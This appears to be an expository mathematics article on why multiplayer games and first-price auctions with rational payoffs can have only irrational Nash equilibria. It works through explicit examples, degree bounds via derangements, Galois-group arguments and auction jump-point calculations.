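An ante of 1 and a bet of 2 give 2 − √(5/3), or about 0.709. An ante of 9 and a bet of 23 give 3/4, and the rest of that equilibrium is rational too, with player 3 bluffing 17/40 of the time. Throughout this range, players 1 and 2 each lose a²/(8(a + b)) per hand on average, which is rational even when α is not. If the ante is more than four times the bet, everyone betting on every hand is an equilibrium, so nobody needs to randomise.

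Bilò and Mavronicolas (2014) give a much smaller example in *Complexity of rational and irrational Nash equilibria*, with three players, two actions each, and payoffs from 0 to 3. According to Orzech and Rinard, the game's only equilibrium has the probabilities (25 − √409)/12, (13 + √409)/60 and (21 − √409)/2, or about 0.398, 0.554 and 0.388.

### Zero-sum games

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game, but the zero-sum condition is a much weaker restriction with three players. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

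They also give a three-player zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is irrational. Player 1 always pays players 2 and 3 equal amounts, and the table shows how much each receives.

| Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 1 plays first | Player 1 plays second |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 2 | 0 |
| first | second | 1 | 1 |
| second | first | 1 | 1 |
| second | second | 0 | 3 |

In the equilibrium, players 2 and 3 play their first action with the same probability q. Player 1 then loses an average of 2q per opponent by playing the first action and 2q(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² by playing the second. These losses are equal when 2q² = 3(1 − q)², or q² − 6q + 3 = 0, so q = 3 − √6, about 0.551. If player 1 plays the first action with probability p, players 2 and 3 are indifferent between their actions when p = (1 − p)(2 − q), which gives p = 1 − 1/√6, about 0.592. Players 2 and 3 each receive an average of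 6 − 2√6, about 1.101.

If players 2 and 3 could coordinate, they would act as a single player in a two-player zero-sum game. They would both play first with probability 3/5 and both play second with probability 2/5, and each would receive 6/5. As in the √13 game, the square root appears only because the players have to randomise separately.

### Payoffs of only 0 and 1

In a win-lose game, every payoff is 0 or 1. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) gives an example in which players 1 and 2 have two actions and player 3 has three.

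| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays first | Player 3 plays second | Player 3 plays third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| first | second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| second | first | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| second | second | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

A check of all possible supports shows that every player uses every action in equilibrium. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play first. Player 3's first action wins when player 2 plays first, the second wins when player 1 plays second, and the third wins when player 1 plays first and player 2 plays second. Player 3 is therefore indifferent when

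x₂ = 1 − x₁ = x₁(1 − x₂).

The first equation gives x₁ = 1 − x₂, so the second becomes x₂ = (1 − x₂)². Its solution is x₂ = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, which gives x₁ = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The other players' conditions determine player 3's probabilities, which are (1 + √5)/8, (5 − √5)/8 and 1/4. The equilibrium is irrational even though the last of these probabilities is rational.

### Anonymous games

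In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many of the others choose each action, but not on who chooses it. In *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, Goldberg and Turchetta (2014) answer an open question by constructing a three-player, two-action game whose only equilibrium is irrational. The table gives each player's payoffs by the number of opponents who choose the first action.

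| Player | Own action | 0 opponents | 1 opponent | 2 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | second | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Player 1's first action pays half the number of opponents who play first, or (x₂ + x₃)/2 on average, and the second pays (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃). Setting the two actions equal for each player gives

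- (3/2)(x₂ + x₃) − x₂x₃ = 1
- (5/4)(x₁ + x₃) − x₁x₃ = 1
- (1/2)(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₂ = 1.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is x₁ = (√241 − 7)/12, x₂ = (√241 − 7)/16 and x₃ = (23 − √241)/36, or about 0.710, 0.533 and 0.208.

If player 3 always plays second, the other two players are indifferent when x₁ = 4/5 and x₂ = 2/3. These values are rational, but this is not an equilibrium because player 3 would earn 8/15 by playing first and only 4/15 by playing second.

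The players in this example have different payoff tables. If all the players in an anonymous game with two actions share the same table, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, as Goldberg and Turchetta also show. Starting with everyone playing the second action, we can find one by moving players one at a time to the first action, as long as the next player strictly gains by moving. When this stops, nobody still playing the second action wants to move. Nobody playing the first action wants to go back either, because the last player to move gained by moving and the others playing the first action face the same payoffs as that player.

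The market-entry game has such a shared table. The procedure stops after one player enters, which gives a rational equilibrium, even though the only equilibrium in which all three players enter with the same probability involves √2.

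## How complicated can equilibrium probabilities become?

Every game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities are all algebraic numbers, so players never need a number like π. But some games with four players and two actions each have only one equilibrium, and its probabilities can't be written as formulas using square roots, cube roots or higher roots.

### Why some equilibrium is always algebraic

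A list of probabilities is an equilibrium if it satisfies finitely many polynomial conditions. No probability is negative, each player's probabilities add up to 1, and for any two actions a and b of the same player,

(probability of a) × (payoff of b − payoff of a) ≤ 0.

In equilibrium, if a player uses an action with positive probability, no other action gives that player a higher expected payoff. These expected payoffs are polynomials in the opponents' probabilities, with rational coefficients. In *A Characterization of Sets of Equilibrium Payoffs of Finite Games* (2023), Vigeral uses these conditions to show that the equilibria form a semialgebraic set, meaning one defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

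By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, the values that a single probability takes in such a set also form a semialgebraic set. On a line, this is a finite collection of points and intervals, and the points and interval endpoints are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The set of equilibria includes its own boundary, so player 1's first probability has a largest equilibrium value, which must be algebraic. We can fix that value and repeat the argument for each remaining probability. The coefficients may now be algebraic instead of rational, but the roots of such polynomials are algebraic too. The result is an equilibrium in which every probability is algebraic, so if a game has only one equilibrium, all of its probabilities are algebraic.

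The argument does not produce rational numbers because the conditions include equations. Schaefer and Štefankovič point out in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals* that any solvable system of strict inequalities has a rational solution, whereas an equation may have only irrational solutions, as x² = 2 does.

### A limit on the degree

The degree of an algebraic number is the lowest degree of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. Rational numbers have degree 1, √13 has degree 2 and ∛2 has degree 3. The other roots of this lowest-degree polynomial are the number's conjugates, so the conjugate of √13 is −√13.

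Conjugates limit the degree of equilibrium probabilities. In the √13 game, the indifference conditions remain true if we replace √13 with −√13 everywhere, because the calculation uses only the fact that the square is 13. The equations therefore have a second solution, x₁ ≈ 1.768, x₂ ≈ 0.189 and x₃ ≈ −3.303, although these values cannot all be probabilities.

Every conjugate of an equilibrium probability appears in some solution of the indifference conditions, though that solution may contain negative or complex numbers. If the equilibrium is isolated, meaning that no other solutions lie arbitrarily close to it, then each conjugate appears in an isolated solution. The degree of the probability is therefore at most the number of isolated complex solutions.

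To see how many solutions there can be, take three players with two actions each and suppose that the payoff differences are

- f₁ = (x₂ − 1/3)(x₃ − 2/3)
- f₂ = (x₃ − 1/3)(x₁ − 2/3)
- f₃ = (x₁ − 1/3)(x₂ − 2/3).

To make all three zero, we choose one factor from each line and set it to zero. The chosen factors must contain three different unknowns, because otherwise one unknown would need two different values. The two ways to do this give two equilibria, one in which every player plays the first action with probability 1/3 and one in which every player plays it with probability 2/3.

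With more players, each solution likewise matches every player with another player's probability, using each probability once. Mathematicians call such a matching a derangement. There are 2 derangements of three objects, 9 of four and 44 of five. For n objects, the number is n!/e, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Payoff differences that do not factor in this way cannot have more isolated solutions, not counting solutions that contain a zero. Those don't matter here because a nonzero number has no conjugate equal to zero. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) derives this limit from Bernstein's theorem, which bounds the number of solutions based on which products of unknowns appear in the equations. *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria* (McKelvey and McLennan, 1994) had already shown that a game can have at most this many nondegenerate fully mixed equilibria,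 and that some game reaches the limit.

For games where players can have more than two actions, *Counting derangements and Nash equilibria* (Vidunas, 2014) explains the limit with playing cards. Each player starts with one card fewer than their number of actions. A dealer shuffles all the cards together and deals each player as many cards as they started with. The limit is the number of possible deals in which no player gets back any of their own cards.

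When two players have the same number of actions, the only such deal is the one in which they swap hands. The degree is then 1, which agrees with the fact that isolated equilibria of two-player games are rational. With three players and three actions each, there are 10 deals, as HomotopyContinuation.jl's *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria* also reports. Player 1 gets both of player 2's cards in one deal, neither in another, and one in each of the other eight. With three players and four actions each, the limit is 56.

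This limit applies only to isolated solutions. Orzech and Rinard deal with the other cases for three players with two actions each, but leave general upper bounds to a later version of their 2026 note.

### A four-player game with no formula

Orzech and Rinard give a game with four players, two actions each and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. The payoff differences are

- f₁ = x₂x₃x₄ + 2x₂x₃ − 2x₂ − 2x₃x₄ + 1
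- f₂ = 3x₁x₃x₄ − 3x₁x₃ + x₁ − x₃x₄ + x₃ − x₄
- f₃ = x₁x₄ − x₁ − 2x₄ + 1
- f₄ = −x₁x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₂ − 1.

They check the eight cases in which some player does not randomise and find no equilibrium, so all four differences must be zero. Setting f₃ = 0 gives x₁ in terms of x₄. Then f₂ = 0 gives x₃, and f₁ = 0 gives x₂:

- x₁ = (1 − 2x₄)/(1 − x₄)
- x₃ = (x₄² − 3x₄ + 1)/((1 − x₄)(2 − 5x₄))
- x₂ = (1 − 2x₃x₄)/(2 − 2x₃ − x₃x₄).

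Substituting these into f₄ = 0 and clearing the denominators leaves one equation for x₄:

5x₄⁶ − 44x₄⁵ + 143x₄⁴ − 163x₄³ + 85x₄² − 21x₄ + 2 = 0.

Only two of its six roots are real, about 0.320 and 0.423. The larger one would make x₃ greater than 1, so x₄ ≈ 0.320. The other probabilities are x₁ ≈ 0.529, x₂ ≈ 0.846 and x₃ ≈ 0.523, and each also has degree 6.

The degree is 6 instead of 9 because f₃ does not contain x₂. Three of the nine derangements match player 3 with x₂, and removing them leaves six.

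To confirm that x₄ has degree 6, Orzech and Rinard need to show that the polynomial doesn't factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients. At x₄ = 39, the polynomial equals 13,945,135,583, which is prime. If it had two such factors with whole-number coefficients, their values at 39 would multiply to this prime, so one of them would be 1 or −1. That is impossible because 39 is too far from all the roots for either factor to have so small a value there.

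A number of degree 6 can still have a formula. For example, ∛√2 has degree 6, as a root of y⁶ − 2. Whether a formula exists depends on the polynomial's Galois group, which is the set of ways to rearrange its roots so that every polynomial equation between them with rational coefficients remains true. The roots of y⁶ − 2 come in pairs that add up to zero, so every rearrangement in its group must keep each pair together. The roots of the game's polynomial have no special relations of this kind, and its group, known as S₆, contains all 720 rearrangements of the six roots.

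A formula builds a number in steps, each taking a square root, cube root or higher root of a number already available. The equations between the polynomial's roots may then also use the new number, so fewer rearrangements may keep them all true. A formula for x₄ would have to reduce the group until no remaining rearrangement moves x₄. Taking a suitable square root reduces the 720 rearrangements to 360, but taking further roots of any order removes none of these, and some of them still move x₄. So x₄ has no formula of this kind. Orzech and Rinard call such numbers "irradical" and find that all four probabilities are irradical. Still, x₄ can be described exactly as the only root of its polynomial between 0.3 and 0.4.

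Every polynomial equation of degree 4 or less can be solved using radicals, such as square and cube roots. A game with two actions per player and a single equilibrium therefore needs at least four players to have irradical probabilities, which cannot be written using radicals.

### Larger numbers of players

Orzech and Rinard also construct a five-player game, again with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, whose only equilibrium has probabilities of degree 26. The Galois group of each minimal polynomial contains every rearrangement of the polynomial's 26 roots, so these probabilities are irradical too.

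Games with more players can be built by combining separate smaller games. Eight players can form two four-player games, and nine can form a four-player and a five-player game. Each smaller game has a single equilibrium and neither group affects the other's payoffs, so the combined game also has a single equilibrium.

This does not work for 6, 7 or 11 players, because these numbers are not sums of fours and fives. For these, Orzech and Rinard add two players who copy someone in one of the games. Suppose the copied player plays the first action with probability x, strictly between 0 and 1. The two new players, B and C, play their first actions with probabilities b and c. Playing the first action instead of the second gains B x − c and gains C b − x. If b were 0, C would choose c = 0, but then B would prefer b = 1. If b were 1, C would choose c = 1, but then B would prefer b = 0. So B randomises,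 which requires c = x. Then C also randomises, which requires b = x.

These combined games never have probabilities of degree higher than 26, but the limit grows quickly. Orzech and Rinard proved in a 2026 note that the limit is reached for every number of players from four up.

| Players, with two actions each | Limit on the degree | Degree in the 2025 games | Degree in the 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
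| 3 | 2 | 2 | not covered |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 44 | 26 | 44 |
| 6 | 265 | 6 | 265 |
| 10 | 1,334,961 | 6 | 1,334,961 |

The proof starts from a game in which f₁ = 2x₂ − 1, f₂ = 2x₃ − 1, and so on around a circle, except that the last player's difference has the opposite sign, 1 − 2x₁. In its only equilibrium, every player mixes half and half. Small enough changes to the payoffs leave the game with exactly one equilibrium, which is still fully mixed. Orzech and Rinard show that some rational payoffs close to the original ones give probabilities of the highest possible degree, with a Galois group that contains every rearrangement of the roots. Multiplying by a common denominator then makes the payoffs whole numbers. They found the proof by giving the statement to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then checked it and wrote it out in full.

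The theorem shows that an equilibrium can be much more complicated than the game's description. A payoff table for ten players with two actions each has 10,240 entries, while the minimal polynomial of each equilibrium probability can have more than 1.3 million nonzero coefficients. The theorem does not give an explicit game, however, and the payoffs need not be small.

### Which numbers can appear?

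Orzech and Rinard cite a 1981 result by Kreps that, if payoffs may be irrational, any fully mixed strategies of players with two actions each are the only equilibrium of some game. The circular game is an example with three players. Given target probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, let f₁ = x₂ − p₂, f₂ = x₃ − p₃ and f₃ = p₁ − x₁. In the only equilibrium, each player's probability then equals its target. But the payoffs contain the targets, so irrational targets give irrational payoffs.

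Rational payoffs restrict which probabilities can occur in a unique equilibrium. For example, a three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using only rational numbers and square roots. If such a game has a unique equilibrium, no player can choose an action with probability ∛(1/2) in it.

Cube roots become possible when players have more actions. *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (Datta, 2003) shows how to build a three-player game from any polynomial. If the polynomial has degree d, player 1 has two actions and each of the other two players has d/2 + 1, with d/2 rounded up. In the fully mixed equilibria, the probabilities of player 1's first action are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1. When d is even, the card count for a game of this size is also d, so the construction reaches the limit.

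The following game applies Datta's method to 2a³ − 1. Players 2 and 3 have three actions each.

- Player 1's first action pays 1 if player 3 plays second. The second action pays 1 if player 2 plays first.
- Player 2's first action always pays 0. The second pays 3 if players 1 and 3 both play first, and −1 otherwise. The third pays 1 if player 3 plays first, −1 if player 1 plays first and player 3 plays second, and 0 otherwise.
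- Player 3's first action always pays 0. The second pays 2 if player 2 plays first, minus 1 if player 1 plays first. The third pays 1 if player 2 plays second, −1 if player 2 plays third, and 0 otherwise.

Let a be the probability that player 1 plays first, and let b₁, b₂, b₃ and c₁, c₂, c₃ be the probabilities of players 2 and 3. If everyone uses every action, the indifference conditions are

c₂ = b₁, 4ac₁ = 1, c₁ = ac₂, 2b₁ = a and b₂ = b₃.

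So b₁ and c₂ both equal a/2, and c₁ equals a²/2. The condition 4ac₁ = 1 then becomes 2a³ = 1, which gives a = ∛(1/2), or about 0.794. The game has no other fully mixed equilibrium, but it does have a pure equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 each play their first strategy and player 3 plays their second. Datta's results cover only fully mixed equilibria, so they don't rule out rational equilibria like this one.

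Datta also proves a more general theorem, that the solution set of any system of polynomial equations, which might be a curve or a surface, is isomorphic to the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. "Isomorphic" here means that the two sets have the same shape, possibly after adding extra dimensions, but their points can have different coordinates. For example, a set containing only √2 is isomorphic to a set containing only 1/2. Orzech and Rinard therefore do not regard the theorem as a source of irrational equilibria, although Datta's construction for a single polynomial does preserve the roots.

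An earlier result by Bubelis (1979) avoids the problem of additional equilibria. *Universality of Nash Components* (Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2012) describes it as follows. For every real algebraic number, there is a three-player game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium gives some player that number as an expected payoff. If the number is irrational, at least one equilibrium probability must be irrational too, because rational probabilities would give rational expected payoffs. But not every player's probabilities need to be irrational. Orzech and Rinard note that in Bubelis's games, player 3 can play every action with equal probability.

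Bubelis also showed how to turn a game with any number of players into a three-player game. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), this preserves the degree of the equilibrium probabilities. Three-player games with enough actions can therefore require probabilities of as high a degree as games with more players. No such conversion to two players is possible, because two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities.

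*Structure of the sets of Nash equilibria of finite games* (Vigeral, 2021) extends Bubelis's result to all players' payoffs at once. For any list of three or more real algebraic numbers, there is a game with integer payoffs and one player per number. The game has a single equilibrium, in which each player's expected payoff is their number on the list.

Vigeral's 2023 paper shows that with three or more players, the possible sets of equilibrium payoffs are exactly the nonempty, closed and bounded semialgebraic sets. The construction uses actions that nobody plays. Suppose a player earns 0 in equilibrium and has two unused actions that pay g and −g, where g depends on the opponents' probabilities. Neither action can pay more than 0 in equilibrium, so g must be 0. Pairs of actions like this can force one probability to equal the product of two others, and using them repeatedly can build any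 polynomial. But with two players, the equilibrium payoffs of a game with whole-number payoffs form a finite collection of rectangles with rational corners, where a rectangle may be just a line segment or a point.

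## Why can a first-price auction with rational data have only an irrational equilibrium?

In a first-price auction, a bid's chance of winning depends on every rival's bid. The rivals' values are independent, so this chance is a sum of products of their bid probabilities, like an expected payoff in a game with three or more players. Three bidders and two allowed bids are enough for an auction's only equilibrium to be irrational.

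### Values, bids and jump points

The model that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues introduced in 2021 has values between 0 and 1, a finite list of allowed bids that includes 0, and random tie-breaking. Each bidder has a continuous probability distribution over each rival's value. Bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival, but they agree in the examples below. The simplest distributions have a density that is constant on each of finitely many intervals, so a short list of fractions describes them.

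Let H(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. A bidder with value v who bids b expects to earn (v − b)H(b). As v changes, this traces a straight line with slope H(b). Higher bids win at least as often, so their lines are at least as steep, and the best bid can only go up as the value rises. That is why a list of jump points is enough to describe a best response. The lines for two bids b and b′ cross at

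v = (b′H(b′) − bH(b)) / (H(b′) − H(b)).

The model also forbids bids above the bidder's value. Such a bid can only win at a loss, so a bid of 0 always does at least as well.

If the rivals' jump points are rational and the densities are of the simple kind above, every H(b) is rational, and so is every crossing point. The best response to rational strategies is therefore rational. But in an equilibrium, all the bidders' jump points must be best responses to each other, and sometimes no set of rational jump points satisfies this condition.

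### Three bidders and two bids

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with three bidders, values uniform between 0 and 1, and allowed bids of 0 and 1/2. Suppose every bidder bids 0 for values up to a jump point a and 1/2 for higher values. Each rival then bids 0 with probability a.

- A bid of 0 can win only if both rivals also bid 0, and then it wins one time in three. Its winning probability is a²/3.
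- A bid of 1/2 always wins if both rivals bid 0, half the time if one of them does, and a third of the time if neither does. Its winning probability is a² + a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/3, which equals (1 + a + a²)/3.

A bidder whose value is exactly a must be indifferent between the two bids, so

a · a² = (a − 1/2)(1 + a + a²).

The cubes cancel, leaving a² + a − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

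Since a + a² = 1, a bid of 1/2 wins with probability exactly 2/3 in this equilibrium, while a bid of 0 wins with probability (1 − a)/3, or about 0.127. A bidder with value 0.8 has an expected payoff of 0.200 from bidding 1/2 and 0.102 from bidding 0. For a bidder with value 0.55, the payoffs are 0.033 and 0.070. The seller's expected revenue is also irrational, at (1 − a³)/2 = 1 − a, or about 0.382.

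Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that every auction in their model has an equilibrium by applying Brouwer's theorem to a rule much like Nash's. At each jump point, the rule compares the earnings of the lower bid with those of the best higher bid. It moves the jump point up by the difference if the lower bid earns more and down if it earns less, while keeping the jump points in order and preventing bids above value. In the example, the rule replaces a with a + (1 − a − a²)/6. Starting from 1/2, it gives 13/24, then 1967/3456, and so on, but the only point between 1/2 and 1 that the rule doesn't move is 0.618….

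### Why there is no other equilibrium

The calculation assumes that all three bidders use the same jump point. To show that every equilibrium is irrational, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also rule out equilibria in which the bidders behave differently or use strategies that a jump point cannot describe.

In any equilibrium, a bid of 0 has a positive chance of winning. Otherwise some rival would bid 1/2 with probability 1, even with values below 1/2. That rival would sometimes win at a loss and would do better by bidding 0 at those values. Both bids can therefore win, so bidding above one's value would lose money on average, and nobody does it. Nobody lowers their bid as their value rises either, because the expected payoff from bidding 1/2 rises faster with value than the payoff from bidding 0. Every equilibrium is therefore described by three jump points a₁, a₂ and a₃, each between 1/2 and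 1, at which the bidders switch from bidding 0 to bidding 1/2.

Given a₂ and a₃, bidder 1 is indifferent between the bids at the value

1/2 + a₂a₃/(2 + a₂ + a₃).

This is largest when a₂ and a₃ are both 1, and even then it is only 3/4. Bidder 1 therefore does switch to 1/2 at some value below 1, and a₁ must equal this expression. Multiplying out gives

2a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ = 1 + a₂a₃ + a₂/2 + a₃/2.

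Bidder 2 has the same equation with a₁ and a₂ exchanged. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (a₁ − a₂)(5/2 + 2a₃) = 0. The second factor is positive, so a₁ = a₂, and the same argument gives a₂ = a₃. All three jump points are therefore equal, and the quadratic equation above determines their value.

### More bidders, higher degrees

A direct calculation extends the example to n bidders with the same values and bids. If everyone uses the jump point a, a bid of 0 wins with probability aⁿ⁻¹/n. For a bid of 1/2, symmetry gives a shortcut. At least one bidder bids 1/2 with probability 1 − aⁿ, and the winner is then one of those who did. Each of the n bidders bids 1/2 with probability 1 − a and then wins with probability H(1/2), so n(1 − a)H(1/2) = 1 − aⁿ. Dividing gives

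H(1/2) = (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)/n.

The indifference condition aⁿ = (a − 1/2)(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) then simplifies to

a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

| Bidders | Condition | Jump point | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a + a² = 1 | 0.618 | 2 |
| 4 | a + a² + a³ = 1 | 0.544 | 3 |
| 5 | a + … + a⁴ = 1 | 0.519 | 4 |
| 6 | a + … + a⁵ = 1 | 0.509 | 5 |
| 10 | a + … + a⁹ = 1 | 0.5005 | 9 |

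With two bidders, both always bid 0. With many bidders, a bid of 0 almost never wins, so bidders switch to 1/2 almost as soon as their value exceeds 1/2.

For three or more bidders, the jump point is always irrational, because neither 1 nor −1, the only possible rational roots, solves the equation.

The degree is exactly n − 1. To see this, let z be any other root of the polynomial. Multiplying the condition by 1 − a shows that 2a = 1 + aⁿ, and likewise 2z = 1 + zⁿ. Subtracting these and dividing by z − a gives

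2 = zⁿ⁻¹ + zⁿ⁻²a + … + aⁿ⁻¹.

If the absolute value of z were at most 1, the right-hand side could reach 1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹ = 2 only when z = 1, which is not a root. So every root other than a has absolute value greater than 1. Now suppose that the polynomial factored into two polynomials of lower degree with whole-number coefficients. The factor without the root a would have a constant term greater than 1 in absolute value, because that term is, apart from its sign, the product of the factor's roots. But the two constant terms multiply to −1, so each must be 1 or −1, which is a contradiction.

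With six bidders, the jump point cannot even be written using radicals, since the Galois group of its degree-5 polynomial contains all 120 rearrangements of the five roots. This follows because the polynomial is irreducible over the rationals but splits modulo 3 into irreducible factors of degrees 2 and 3.

These auctions have no asymmetric equilibria either. With three or more bidders, a bidder with value 1 always prefers to bid 1/2, so everyone has a jump point below 1. Take any two bidders, with jump points a₁ and a₂, and hold the others fixed. Let A be the probability that one of the two wins with a bid of 1/2 when the other bids 0, and let B be the same probability when the other also bids 1/2. At their jump points, the two bidders earn the same from bidding 0, because both payoffs are a₁a₂ times the same number. Their payoffs from bidding 1/2 must therefore be equal too:

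(a₁ − 1/2)(a₂A + (1 − a₂)B) = (a₂ − 1/2)(a₁A + (1 − a₁)B).

This reduces to (a₁ − a₂)(A + B)/2 = 0, so a₁ = a₂.

### What produces the irrational numbers

The degree grows in these examples because the winning probability contains one factor for each rival. In general, H(b) is a sum over the ways some rivals can tie at b while the rest bid less, and each term is a product of n − 1 probabilities.

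With two bidders, each has only one rival, so the indifference condition doesn't multiply rivals' probabilities together. It still multiplies the bidder's own jump point by the rival's probabilities, but this causes no irrational numbers if the values are uniform. Suppose the allowed bids are 0, b and c, and both bidders use all three, with jump points s and t. The bids win with probabilities s/2, (s + t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. Indifference between 0 and b at value s simplifies to st = b(s + t). Substituting this into the condition for indifference between b and c at value t gives t = c(1 + t). For b = 1/4 and c = 2/5, the solution is t = 2/3 and s = 2/5.

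The cancellation fails for other distributions. Suppose the density is 3/2 for values below 1/2 and 1/2 for higher values, and the allowed bids are 0, 1/5 and 1/3. The same calculation gives s = (1 + t)/(5t + 2) and 19t² − 8t − 3 = 0, so t = (4 + √73)/19 ≈ 0.660 and s ≈ 0.313. This is the only equilibrium in which both bidders use the same strategy. Irrational jump points can therefore arise with a single rival, although the 0.618 example needs two.

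The finite list of bids also matters. If the three bidders with uniform values could bid any amount, each would bid two thirds of their value. When both rivals do so, a bid of b wins with probability (3b/2)², and the expected payoff (v − b)(3b/2)² is largest at b = 2v/3. More generally, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that when bids are continuous and all values come from the same distribution, described by polynomials on finitely many intervals, there is an exact equilibrium in which every rational value leads to a rational bid.

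### Auctions with finitely many values

If the values also come from a finite list, there may be no equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Heymann (2026) studies an auction with two bidders and allowed bids of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each bidder has value 0 with probability 2/3 and value 1 with probability 1/3. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. The table shows what a bidder with value 1 expects to earn, depending on what the rival bids when the rival's value is 1.

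| Rival's bid at value 1 | Bid 0 | Bid 0.1 | Bid 0.2 | Bid 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | **0.900** | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.750 | **0.800** | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.667 | **0.700** |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | **0.600** | 0.533 | 0.583 |

A bidder does best to outbid the rival by one step until the rival bids 0.3, and then to drop to 0.1 and win only when the rival's value is 0. No two bids in the table are best responses to each other, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, and each bid earns 42/65.

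With continuous values, a small shift in a jump point changes the rival's bid probabilities only slightly. In this example, a bidder who plays a pure strategy and changes their bid at value 1 moves a probability of 1/3 from one bid to another all at once.

*On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with two bidders, in which bids are multiples of 1/12 and the value is 0 with probability 151/198. Whatever pure strategies they choose, one of them can gain at least 1/72 by switching strategies.

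Some auctions with finitely many values do have pure equilibria. In *The importance of being discrete*, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020) consider two bidders under a rule without ties and find exactly two symmetric equilibria. Everyone bids half their value in both, rounded down in one and up in the other.

If bidders may randomise, an equilibrium always exists when the lists of values and bids are finite, because treating each combination of a bidder and a value as a separate player turns the auction into an ordinary finite game. With infinitely many possible bids, an equilibrium may not exist. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (Shen, Wang and Zuo, 2019) repeats an example by Maskin and Riley in which bids can be any amount up to the bidder's value. One bidder has value 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the other always has value 1.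 If the second bidder bids 1, the first bidder, when their value is 2, wants to bid just above 1, but there is no smallest number above 1. This auction has no equilibrium if ties are broken at random.

Treating each pair of bidder and value as a separate player also explains why Heymann's equilibrium is rational. With two bidders, each player's expected payoff is a sum over the rival's possible values, and each term depends on the rival's bid probabilities for only one of those values. The game is therefore polymatrix, so every two-bidder auction with finite lists of rational values and bids has a rational equilibrium.

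### Moving between finite and continuous values

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) show how to convert an auction with discrete values into one with continuous values, and vice versa. To make the values continuous, they replace each value with a short interval of width δ that has the same total probability. A pure strategy in the new auction may switch bids inside such an interval, and the share of the interval assigned to each bid becomes the probability of that bid in the original auction. In Heymann's example, the value 1 becomes an interval just below 1, and the jump points of the symmetric equilibrium divide it in proportions close to 4 : 3 : 6.

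In the other direction, they cut the range of values into intervals of width at most δ and move each interval's probability to its lower end. They spread a bidder's randomised bids at each of these values across the interval in increasing order, giving each bid a share of the interval's probability equal to the probability of that bid. This requires higher values to go with higher bids. Either conversion changes a bidder's value by at most δ, so an equilibrium of one auction becomes a strategy profile of the other in which no bidder can gain more than δ by deviating.

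Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, use a similar connection to transfer existence results. They prove that even when the bidders' values are affiliated, a form of positive correlation, there is a randomised equilibrium in which higher values lead to higher bids.

Converting to finitely many values does not preserve irrationality. When the uniform values in the 0.618 example are replaced with 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, each with probability 1/10, the auction has a rational equilibrium in which bidders bid 1/2 if their value is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Each rival then bids 0 with probability 0.7, so a bid of 0 wins with probability 0.163 and a bid of 1/2 with probability 0.73. At value 0.7, bidding 1/2 earns 0.146 and bidding 0 earns 0.114. At value 0.6, bidding 1/2 earns 0.073 and bidding 0 earns 0.098.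 In the original auction, switching at 0.7 is not an equilibrium, but nobody can gain more than 0.032 by deviating. Every finer grid also has a rational equilibrium, in which bidders switch at the first grid value above 0.618….

The 2024 paper also notes that when values and bids come from finite lists, every pure equilibrium is rational because it consists only of allowed bids, which are rational. An auction of this kind with only irrational equilibria would therefore need at least three bidders and no pure equilibrium. The main text of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues contains no such example and refers to the 2021 paper for irrational equilibria in auctions.

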